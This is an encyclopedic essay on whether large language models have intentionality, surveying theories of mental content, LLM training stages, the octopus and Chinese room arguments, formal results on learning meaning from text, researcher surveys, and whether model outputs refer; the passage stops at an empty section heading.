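# Whether large language models have intentionality, and how it could emerge in more capable or differently trained systems

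## What it would mean for a language model to have intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, a wish for coffee is about coffee, and regret over a quarrel is about the quarrel. A pebble isn't about anything. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and held that all mental states, and only mental states, have this property. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the image behind it, in which the mind is a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

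Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write sentences that readers take to be about things like rain and coffee. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree on whether any state of such a program is itself about those things. They disagree partly about the models themselves, but more about what it takes for a state to be about something, because rival theories set different tests and a model may pass one and fail another.

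### Aboutness, intention and consciousness

Being about something differs from relations such as kicking because the object need not exist. A child can wait for Father Christmas, and people can think about dinosaurs, which are extinct, and about numbers, which have no location. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, counts the name "Zeus" as a case of intentionality because it purports to be about something, even though Zeus does not exist. Two thoughts can also be about the same thing in different ways. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this may believe that Hesperus is shining and deny that Phosphorus is. Philosophers therefore distinguish the reference of a word or thought, which is the thing it picks out, from its content, which is roughly what it represents that thing as being.

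Intention is a much narrower idea than intentionality. An intention is a commitment to a course of action, such as finishing a letter today. That intention is about the letter, so it has intentionality, but so do beliefs, fears and perceptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between the two ideas peripheral. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how intentions differ from beliefs. A customer uses the list as instructions, so if the basket does not match it, the customer has made a mistake. A detective follows the customer and lists each purchase, and if that list does not match the basket, the list needs correcting. Beliefs and perceptions are like the detective's list, while desires and intentions are like the customer's. Evidence that a language model has states like beliefs or perceptions would therefore leave open whether it wants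 or intends anything.

Communicative intent is narrower still. On Paul Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to have some effect on her hearers, typically a belief, through their recognising that intention. Someone who silently notices that the milk has gone off has a thought about milk but no communicative intent. So proving that chatbots lack communicative intent would not prove that none of their states is about anything, without the further premise that words can get their meaning only from such intent. Grice's followers tried to explain the meaning of words through what speakers intend to convey. Speaks reports that their critics point to people who use language only to think, and to ordinary conversations in which nobody seems to have such elaborate intentions.

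Consciousness here means what it is like to have a headache or taste coffee. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, observe that philosophers in recent decades widely took consciousness to be independent of intentionality, and that several now reject this. The ordinary case for independence is that a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green, so aboutness seems possible without feeling. In addition, a throbbing pain is a feeling, but it is not obvious what it is about.

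### Original and derived intentionality

A blue line on a street map is about a river because a cartographer drew it to stand for the river and readers use it that way. A sentence in a book gets its meaning in the same way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because its makers or users give it a meaning. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has without anyone interpreting it. Thoughts are the standard example. People could think about percentages before any convention gave the sign "%" its meaning.

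The text on a chatbot's screen has at least derived intentionality, because people read and understand it. It is harder to say whether the program has any intentionality of its own. If it does, that intentionality might belong to a pattern of numbers inside the network, as it might belong to a pattern of firing neurons in a brain. Or it might belong to the whole system, just as a person, and not a part of her brain, believes that it is raining. A theory can attribute intentionality to one of these and not the other.

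Daniel Dennett rejected any sharp line between original and derived intentionality. He argued that natural selection built human minds, so human intentionality is itself the product of something else, just as a machine's is. This argument is weaker if original intentionality means, as Speaks defines it, intentionality that no other intentional phenomenon explains, because natural selection has no thoughts from which human intentionality could be derived. But the argument still challenges anyone who denies that machines have original intentionality simply because people made them. Engineers choose the data and the scoring rule for a language model, and then an automatic procedure sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose. The fact that a model is an artefact doesn't settle whether content that arises in this way would be derived from the engineers.

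### A gauge that sticks

A car's fuel gauge shows why theories of content spend so much effort on error. While the gauge works, its needle moves with the amount of petrol in the tank. If the needle sticks at half and the tank then runs dry, the needle is wrong about how much petrol is left. To be wrong, it must still be about petrol, even though it no longer moves with the amount in the tank. Being about petrol therefore can't consist in moving with the amount of petrol.

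A second fault in the fuel gauge makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that on a steep hill the petrol runs to one end of the tank, lifts the float and sends the needle to full. If a needle position represents whatever causes it, "full" represents "the tank is full or the car is on a hill", so the needle is right on the hill. The same reasoning can turn any mistake into a correct representation. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a small fox that makes someone believe a cat is there. If small foxes are among the causes that determine the belief's content, the belief is about cats or small foxes, and it is true.

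A fuel gauge is wrong when it fails to show the fuel level, because its manufacturer built it to do so. That standard comes from the manufacturer, which makes the gauge's intentionality derived. A theory of original intentionality has to find a standard of correctness that no one else supplies. Similarly, when a language model prints a falsehood, its readers can call the sentence false by their own standards. Someone who credits the model with intentionality has to show that a state of the model was mistaken by a standard that does not depend on the readers.

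### Five accounts of content

Causal and informational theories start from natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire. In the later form of Fred Dretske's analysis, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given normal background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Indication in this sense is never false, so it can't account for a stuck gauge that gives a wrong reading. Dretske came to add that a representation has the *function* of indicating something, which it can fail to do. Fodor looked instead for a difference among the causes themselves. A fox at dusk may trigger someone's DOG state, but only because dogs trigger it. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still trigger it. On Fodor's account, the state is about dogs because its other causes depend on them in this one-sided way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's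 *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the objections. An electrode could trigger the same brain state whether or not dogs ever did. And a dog affects the brain only through its look or sound, so perhaps the state is about the look. Applying Fodor's test to a machine would require finding an internal state that depends on dogs and showing that its false triggers depend on the true one. The problem of intermediaries is especially acute for a system that learned from text alone, since somebody's writing stands between it and every dog.

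Ruth Millikan argued that things can have purposes that nobody intended. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and their doing so explains why hearts exist now. A heart that cannot pump is defective, even though nobody designed it. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. In Millikan's version, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection has shaped the two to cooperate. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so a slap when there is no danger is a false alarm. Many defenders hold that learning can establish functions as evolution does, which makes the theory relevant to trained networks. But selection may not fix content precisely enough. A frog snaps at small dark moving things,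 most of which it can eat, and the facts about its ancestors do not clearly settle whether its visual state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" (Millikan's answer is food). Tyler Burge objects more fundamentally that performing a biological function well is practical success, which is different from truth. Applying teleosemantics to a machine means asking what training selected a state to do and whether the state can fail to do it.

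On conceptual role theories, a concept gets its content from its links with other concepts. Part of having the concept of fuel is being ready to infer "the engine will stop" from "the tank is empty", and "this is fuel" from "this is diesel" but not the reverse. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that such theories do better than causal ones with "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although there is no clear object to point to. One known difficulty is holism. If every link helps to fix meaning, a single change of opinion alters the meaning of everything. Another is that links inside a system may never determine the conditions under which a thought is true. Woodward, a critic of these theories, argues that internal roles alone leave content indeterminate and that links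 to the world must be added. The test for a machine is whether its states combine and lead to one another as the concept requires, in unfamiliar cases as well as rehearsed ones. Text contains many traces of inference, so a language model has a better start on this test than on the causal one. It remains disputed whether statistical association between words amounts to inference or only resembles it.

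On the interpretationist view of Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of what it does. This reverses the approach of building beliefs up from the contents of inner parts. In Dennett's method, the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Davidson focused more on speech. He argued that anyone interpreting a stranger's language has to assume that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, so error makes sense only against a background of true belief. The fuel gauge fails the interpretationist test, because anyone who knows about floats and wires can predict the needle without attributing beliefs to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom talk of beliefs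 is a useful device, and raises the question of how the device could predict so well if it describes nothing real. Dennett later answered that the patterns it describes are real enough. For a machine, the test is whether attributing beliefs and desires predicts what it will do in new situations better than a plainer description does. The test is most useful for systems that act over long periods.

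The fifth account makes consciousness the source of all content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the form with most support is a moderate one, on which every actual intentional state either consists in conscious experience or gets its content at least partly from states that do. Its supporters argue that the experience of seeing a red pen on a table already presents an object at a place in front of you, with no interpreter needed. They must also explain how a sleeping person can believe that grass is green. John Searle's answer was that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have the conscious thought. On this account, whether a machine has intentionality depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out. Evidence that satisfied all the other theories would not settle the question. However, on Uriah Kriegel's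 version, unconscious states can have content through the way an ideal conscious interpreter would read them, which might allow an unconscious machine to have derived content. Consciousness might also turn out to consist in causal tracking or conceptual role, in which case the theories need not differ about machines.

Experimenters have proceeded without settling which theory of intentionality is correct. Millière and Buckner describe a working standard that combines causal and teleological ideas. An internal state must carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes behaviour in an intelligible way. In their example, researchers train a small classifier to tell from the network's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Suppose the network then puts a plural verb after a singular subject,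 and the classifier finds "plural" in the internal state. If editing the state towards "singular" brings back the correct verb, the mistake looks like a misrepresentation. But Millière and Buckner add that information and use do not by themselves make a state correct or incorrect, and that this also requires a theory of what the state is for.

### Building a language model

Leaving consciousness aside, these tests depend on how a system came about, what goes on inside it and how it behaves. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list, layer by layer, using the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". After the last layer,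 the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, the program chooses a token (often the most probable), adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training begins with pretraining on existing text, often trillions of words of it. At each position in a document the network distributes its probabilities, and the training program compares them with the token that is really there. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

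loss = −log p(true token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a network that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The formula does not measure whether the text is true, so when a document contains a false sentence, the network gets the lowest loss by giving the false words a high probability.

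The program updates the weights once per batch of examples, not after every token. It averages the loss over the batch, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower that average, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. For a fixed amount of text, the batch size determines the number of updates. A trillion tokens give a million updates in batches of a million tokens, and a hundred thousand in batches of ten million.

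Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations, usually with the same loss. Next, they use reinforcement learning: the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from people's rankings, often through a second network trained to predict them, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Developers use similar training to get a model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. They can also place the model inside an agent, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back in as new text.

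Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from pretraining that a language model only predicts tokens. That inference ignores the later stages of training and confuses the objective that shaped the model with a full description of what it does. Evolution selected frogs for leaving descendants, but describing a frog also requires describing its eyes and tongue.

### Where the model's own outputs come in

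Several arguments about intentionality depend on whether a model's outputs have consequences for the model. On a teleosemantic theory, for instance, it matters a good deal whether training selected the model's states for predicting other people's words or for the results of the model's own words.

| Stage | Input | Part played by the model's own outputs | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
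| Pretraining | Existing text | None: the next input is always the real token | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with sample answers | None, if other people wrote the answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, then the model's own words so far | They are what the score judges | Yes |
| Ordinary use | The user's text, then the model's own words so far | Each token joins the input for the next | No |
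| Use inside an agent | Instructions and the results of earlier actions | They change files or web pages, and the results return as input | Usually not |

Suppose that in pretraining the network gives "stopped" a probability of 0.6 after "The tank was empty, so the car", but the next word in the document is "coughed". Training adjusts the weights slightly, and the network then predicts what follows "coughed", so its prediction of "stopped" never enters the text. In reinforcement learning, a model that wrote "stopped" would continue from that word and receive a score for the whole answer. When a model acts as an agent, a badly chosen command produces an error message, and the model chooses its next action with that message in its input. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, but developers also run reinforcement learning on agents' tasks, and then the outcome of a long series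 of actions changes the weights.

The stages are less distinct in practice than the table suggests. Web text now includes a good deal of writing by earlier models, and developers often use models to write fine-tuning examples. Some also sample many answers from the model they are training and fine-tune it on the best ones, so its own outputs become part of its training data. Pretraining on an earlier model's text is different, because the network being trained did not write that text and its guesses do not change it.

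## A learner that has only text: the octopus thought experiment

A base model learns from text alone, with no record of what the writers meant apart from their words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained this way cannot learn what words mean, however much text it processes. Other researchers had begun to describe the leading models of the time, BERT and GPT-2, as understanding language. Bender and Koller's argument against that description rests largely on a thought experiment about an octopus.

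### From small talk to a bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they start typing messages to each other over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, which cannot visit or see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can accurately predict how B will answer each of A's messages. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and may guess that they are partly interchangeable. But it has never seen a coconut or a rope, and if shown several objects, it could not pick out the one that a given word names.

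Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A as if it were B. The deception works while A writes about her day, since such talk is mainly social and only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O can't build the catapult, because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. According to Bender and Koller, the reply makes sense only because A expects her correspondent to mean something and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

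Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it gave seven, six, ten, five and a scrap of dialogue. They argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

### The argument in premises

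By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and the communicative intents those expressions can evoke, so that M is a set of pairs (e, i). To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i. "Open the window!" goes with the intent that the hearer open a window, and the window is not a piece of language. Intents may also concern bank accounts or purely imaginary worlds. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. They hold that conventional meanings also reach outside language, since there must be some way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. The argument then runs:

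1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model, in the strict sense of a system that learns only to predict strings, has nothing but form in its training data.
3. Form alone carries too little information to recover either M or C.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks the model to run a program. They agree that this would be unfair, and their point is that the training data lack what the task needs. They also cite research finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is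 attending to the same object as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen.

Bender and Koller discuss a weakness in their Java example. Shared code includes unit tests, short programs that specify what result another piece of code should give. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could work out the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which in their view would count as partial grounding.

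Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models lack intentionality. The octopus has many intentional states. It is lonely, forms hypotheses about words and sets out to deceive A. It lacks one kind of content, because nothing in its mind connects "coconut" with coconuts. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still hold that a language model has states about something else, such as words and their patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a wider worry, shared by many critics, that without any tie to the world a system's representations mean something only to an outside interpreter. All of their intentionality would then be derived, but the octopus's ignorance of coconuts is not enough to establish that.

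### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese and answers them by following rules in a library of books. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he understands none. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Bender and Koller's argument is instead about training data. They allow that a system with richer data might learn meaning, whereas Searle thought that even giving the program a robot body would not help. They also expect the octopus's replies to show that it does not understand, while Searle assumes from the start that the man's answers never will.

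In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not just for the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown signs. He argued that some symbols must connect to things through the senses, and that others can then get their meaning by definition. Bender and Koller's octopus argument doesn't require a connection through the senses. They think a label stating that one sentence follows from another might already give a learner something beyond form. Harnad's problem is also closer to the question of original intentionality, because he asks whether the meaning belongs to the system or to its readers, while they ask whether a learner could work out what English speakers mean.

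### Words without anything to point at

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. Their counterexamples include abstract words such as "justice", treaties, which remain in force after someone burns the paper, and an accordion the size of an aphid, which anyone can think about though none exists. They also discuss postage stamps, which could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might even use smells as stamps. No one who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so they cannot give it its meaning. All these stamps share a role, which is that you pay for one and attach it to a letter, and then someone delivers the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, people knew at once that they could use the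 cards to buy stamps.

People also use words for things they could not identify. Most people who can reason with "force equals mass times acceleration" have little idea what mass ultimately is. Before chemistry, nobody could have identified water by its composition, yet the word "water" had meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, and one that matters more for some concepts than others. On this view, the octopus knows part of the role of "coconut" but is missing other parts, including what coconuts look like.

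They also argue that no one could know the third premise is true without looking inside a model. Human concepts shaped the sentences that people wrote, so a learner might work back from the sentences to the concepts, much as astronomers worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. Their evidence includes AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although its training data contained no zinc ions, it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. This shows that a network can infer the effects of something absent from its data, but it leaves open whether any of the network's states is *about* zinc, which is the same question that arises for language models.

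Piantadosi and Hill's reply does not fully answer Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Bender and Koller tie meaning to communicative intents, which can concern imaginary worlds, so aphid-sized accordions are not a counterexample. A harder question is how much of a conceptual network must be connected to things in the world. A person who can't say what mass is can still recognise a brick and a set of scales, whereas the octopus has no such connection for any English word. For example, text can supply the facts that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left, and a learner might reason faultlessly with both without knowing which side is which. It would know most of the conceptual role of "left" and "right" but not what they refer to. Woodward's objection that internal roles leave content indeterminate applies fully here, and Piantadosi and Hill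 don't explain how a text-only system could choose between the two sides. They can reply that knowing most of a word's role is already knowing a good deal of its meaning.

### What mathematicians can prove about text

The computer scientist William Merrill and several groups of co-authors have put parts of this dispute into mathematical form. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) start with unit tests. When a programmer writes a test asserting that two expressions are equal, they usually are, so code contains indirect evidence about values. The researchers imagine a perfect learner with unlimited access to such evidence. It can name any two expressions and a context, and an oracle tells it whether the two have the same value in that context. From the answers, the learner must build a representation of each expression.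 It succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can always tell from two representations and a context whether the values match.

The learner succeeds in simple arithmetic. "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that the oracle returns as equal to "2+6", and uses that string's position as the representation. "8" gets the same number, so the second program can match them.

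Ordinary programs are not transparent, since x can be 3 in one place and 7 in another, and English pronouns shift in a similar way. The learner can fail on such languages. The proof uses a family of tiny languages, each with a hidden number M that may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether a given number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries a thousand values of n and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite or just one more than the largest value tried. However many values the learner tries, getting only yes answers leaves both possibilities open, so its representations must give a wrong answer for at least one language in the family.

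That impossibility holds only if the learner must be perfect in contexts of unlimited size. If n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions when the maximum is a million. A human with eyes and hands who could ask only the same questions would also fail the unlimited version. So the theorem is more about finite evidence than about the lack of a body, and Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The positive result is also limited, because a learner that matches "2+6" with "8" knows that they share a value without knowing what the value is. Merrill and colleagues concede that if meaning consists in identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding does not have it.

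Trained networks show the same dependence on transparency. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained models of the same types as GPT-2 and RoBERTa on expressions in an artificial logical language, without including the expressions' values. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate and compare expressions. Removing only the transparency substantially reduced their performance.

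A second line of work concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has just written the first seldom adds the second, because it would tell the reader nothing new. Facts about meaning therefore leave a trace in which sentences follow which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that this trace can be enough. They assume a model that assigns exactly the right probability to every text, and writers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, for readers who gain nothing from repetition. Under those assumptions, x entails y exactly when

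p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The left side compares how likely a writer is to add y after x with how likely she is to stop there. The right side makes the same comparison for adding y after y. The two sides are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences in a collection of text would be impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that this would take about 10 billion training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A neural network can generalise from fewer examples, but the three researchers doubt that existing networks estimate the probabilities well enough. People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to improve the estimates for such cases.

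Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, though imperfectly, but only with its sign reversed, because entailed sentences were *more* likely to follow and the theory had predicted they would be less likely. The researchers attribute this to people repeating themselves, for instance when they explain something. In their samples, the share of sentences entailed by the previous five ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a news collection, while the idealised writer would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. The proof therefore rests on a false assumption about how people write, but its general conclusion has some support, and models that predicted text better also did better on the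 reversed test.

These results count against the third premise as it applies to inference, because text contains recoverable information about which sentences follow from which others. They don't show that a learner could work out from text what words refer to, because swapping coconuts and mangoes in every possible situation would leave every entailment between sentences about them unchanged.

### Does better performance answer the argument?

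Current chatbots add three and five without trouble, and they respond to a plea about a bear and some sticks with orderly, relevant advice. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated the meaningfulness of sentences by other participants and by GPT-5. Neither the ratings nor people's guesses about which sentences came from a person differed reliably between the two sources. This is weak evidence against Bender and Koller, because they warned that readers supply meaning to anything that looks like language. The chatbots' success with the addition and the bear plea is a more serious problem for them, because they presented GPT-2's failures as symptoms of a limit that no pure language model could overcome.

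Bender and Koller can still defend their argument, because chatbots are not pure language models in their sense. Chatbots' training continues after pretraining and often includes images, and Bender and Koller said from the start that their argument did not cover systems with such additional data. A fair test would use a base model trained only on text. Modern models also learn from far more text than the octopus, O, which overheard only two people. A model trained on much of the web was probably trained on many pages about bears, so a question that was new to O may not be new to the model.

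Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help O, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. The arithmetic learner in the 2021 proof handles infinitely many expressions with one short procedure, without memorising answers, so a system without grounding can generalise, at least in simple languages.

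The argument includes a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning, and the performance of models affects the two differently. The prediction is that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of a speaker whose words connect to the world. Chatbots have not confirmed it in the examples that Bender and Koller chose. The claim about meaning is much harder to refute by performance. By 2020, researchers had begun to build translation systems that learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if these systems matched ordinary ones, but replied that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. Anyone willing to say this about every task can keep the conclusion whatever models do, but then the bear and the catapult no longer support it, and it depends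 entirely on the definition of meaning.

On a different definition, performance could settle whether the octopus understands. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject by the answers a system gives to questions within some range. Nobody can ask every question, but a correct explanation is evidence that the system could answer many similar ones. An interpretationist would accept such evidence, and would have to credit the octopus with some understanding if it kept up its side of the correspondence for years. On a causal theory, the same success would leave open whether anything connected the octopus's states with coconuts.

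### A conscious copier

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness, which some philosophers would say is what language models lack, would not be enough to give their words meaning for the models themselves. He imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski distinguishes procedural intentionality, the directedness of an action at a goal, from semantic intentionality, which belongs to states that can be true or false for the system itself. The copier's drawing has only procedural intentionality. A language model might likewise be conscious and pursue goals while its words get their meaning only from readers.

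The case supports only the conclusion that being conscious while producing signs is not enough to make them meaningful to the person producing them. It does not show that a conscious being could lack semantic intentionality altogether, because the copier has true and false beliefs about the shapes, the pen and how much work remains. The copier has also learned nothing about how hieroglyphs go together, so a better comparison with a language model would be a copier who had studied so many inscriptions that she could continue a damaged one, or spot a forgery because one line contradicted another. It is less obvious that the signs would mean nothing to her, and a conceptual role theorist would say she had started to learn the language.

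Krzanowski adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent, so fluency does not depend on meaning. But the entailment experiments suggest that such a model would differ from one trained on ordinary text. Sentences written by people who mean something have patterns of consistency and entailment that nonsense lacks, and models learn some of these patterns in training. His remaining requirement is that a system be committed to what it represents, and so err by its own standard. This is harder to meet, and the fuel gauge failed it. He holds that present models have no mechanism for such commitment. He grants that a sufficiently complex organisation might produce one, but says that nobody has explained how.

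### What researchers have believed

Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) treated the question as open in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They knew of no definitive reason why future models could never understand language, but thought it far from obvious that they would. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), about 5% of those eligible, with Americans heavily overrepresented. The survey closed in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that *some* model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. So at least roughly one respondent in seven must have thought that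 a text-only model could understand language without agreeing that text-only tests could measure that understanding.

Later surveys asked different questions of different people, so they do not show a trend. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports that 54% of philosophers denied that existing language models know things and 11% affirmed it, while 31% of computer scientists denied it and 34% affirmed it. Asked about such models in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said they could know things. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025, from researchers in several fields, including linguistics and neuroscience. Of these, 29% called current systems intelligent. Just over half said the systems lacked embodiment, but only 23% considered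 embodiment relevant to intelligence.

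## One sentence about Burundi: whether a model's words refer

Given the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", a language model will very probably continue with "Burundi", which makes the sentence true. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses this example to argue that the model still does not know where Burundi is. He holds that if the model knows anything, it knows that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow those other words, and that treating this as knowledge of geography is a category mistake. On his account, the model handles the sentence like any other sequence of tokens, even though people care whether it is true.

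Shanahan makes this claim about the bare model, the network that assigns probabilities to next tokens. A question-answering system adds a program that passes the user's question to the network and returns the reply. He grants that it makes sense to ask whether this larger system has beliefs. For a simple system he answers no, because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do and does not inhabit the world people share.

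Knowing a likely word is different from knowing a fact. A contestant could memorise the answers to a quiz in a language she cannot read, and she would then know which word comes next without knowing anything about Africa. But a system that only predicts words need not be limited to the contestant's kind of knowledge. A geographer who had to guess the next word would also say "Burundi", because she knows the map. A single correct completion is consistent with either kind of knowledge, so telling the two women apart would require trying other sentences, such as one about a lorry that leaves Rwanda by its southern border.

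A model's word "Burundi" might refer to the country even if Shanahan is right about what the model knows. A school atlas knows nothing, yet the word "Burundi" in it refers to Burundi. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's word does refer, and about what would make it refer.

### Names passed along a chain

In Saul Kripke's picture, a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that leads back to an original naming, and a person at the end of the chain can use it while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when she says so. An older view held that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it, but Kripke pointed out that those descriptions are often wrong.

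Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this picture to language models. In an example adapted from theirs, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she had never heard of him before and has no true beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could refer to Peano in the same way. They accept the premise of Bender and Koller's octopus argument that a word's form does not determine what it refers to. But they answer that the words in the training text have a history of use, and that this history connects "Peano" with Peano.

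Kripke added that a person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, because most speakers could not report having it, and that it may amount to little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models can have such an intention, or that they cannot. Steffen Koch (2025) argues that models can do without it. The intention ensures that people go on using a name as others did, and he thinks a model's design ensures the same thing, because engineers build models to apply words as the training texts do.

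Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that Koch misunderstands the training, because web pages give the network only data about which words follow which. He compares this to using his own philosophy books to find out how often "and" occurs in a philosophy book, where what Kant meant would be irrelevant. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because training produces a system that writes "Burundi" where people discussing Burundi wrote it, while counting produces only a number. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, though he accepts that it has no introspective access to its workings.

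### People who use a name without meeting its bearer

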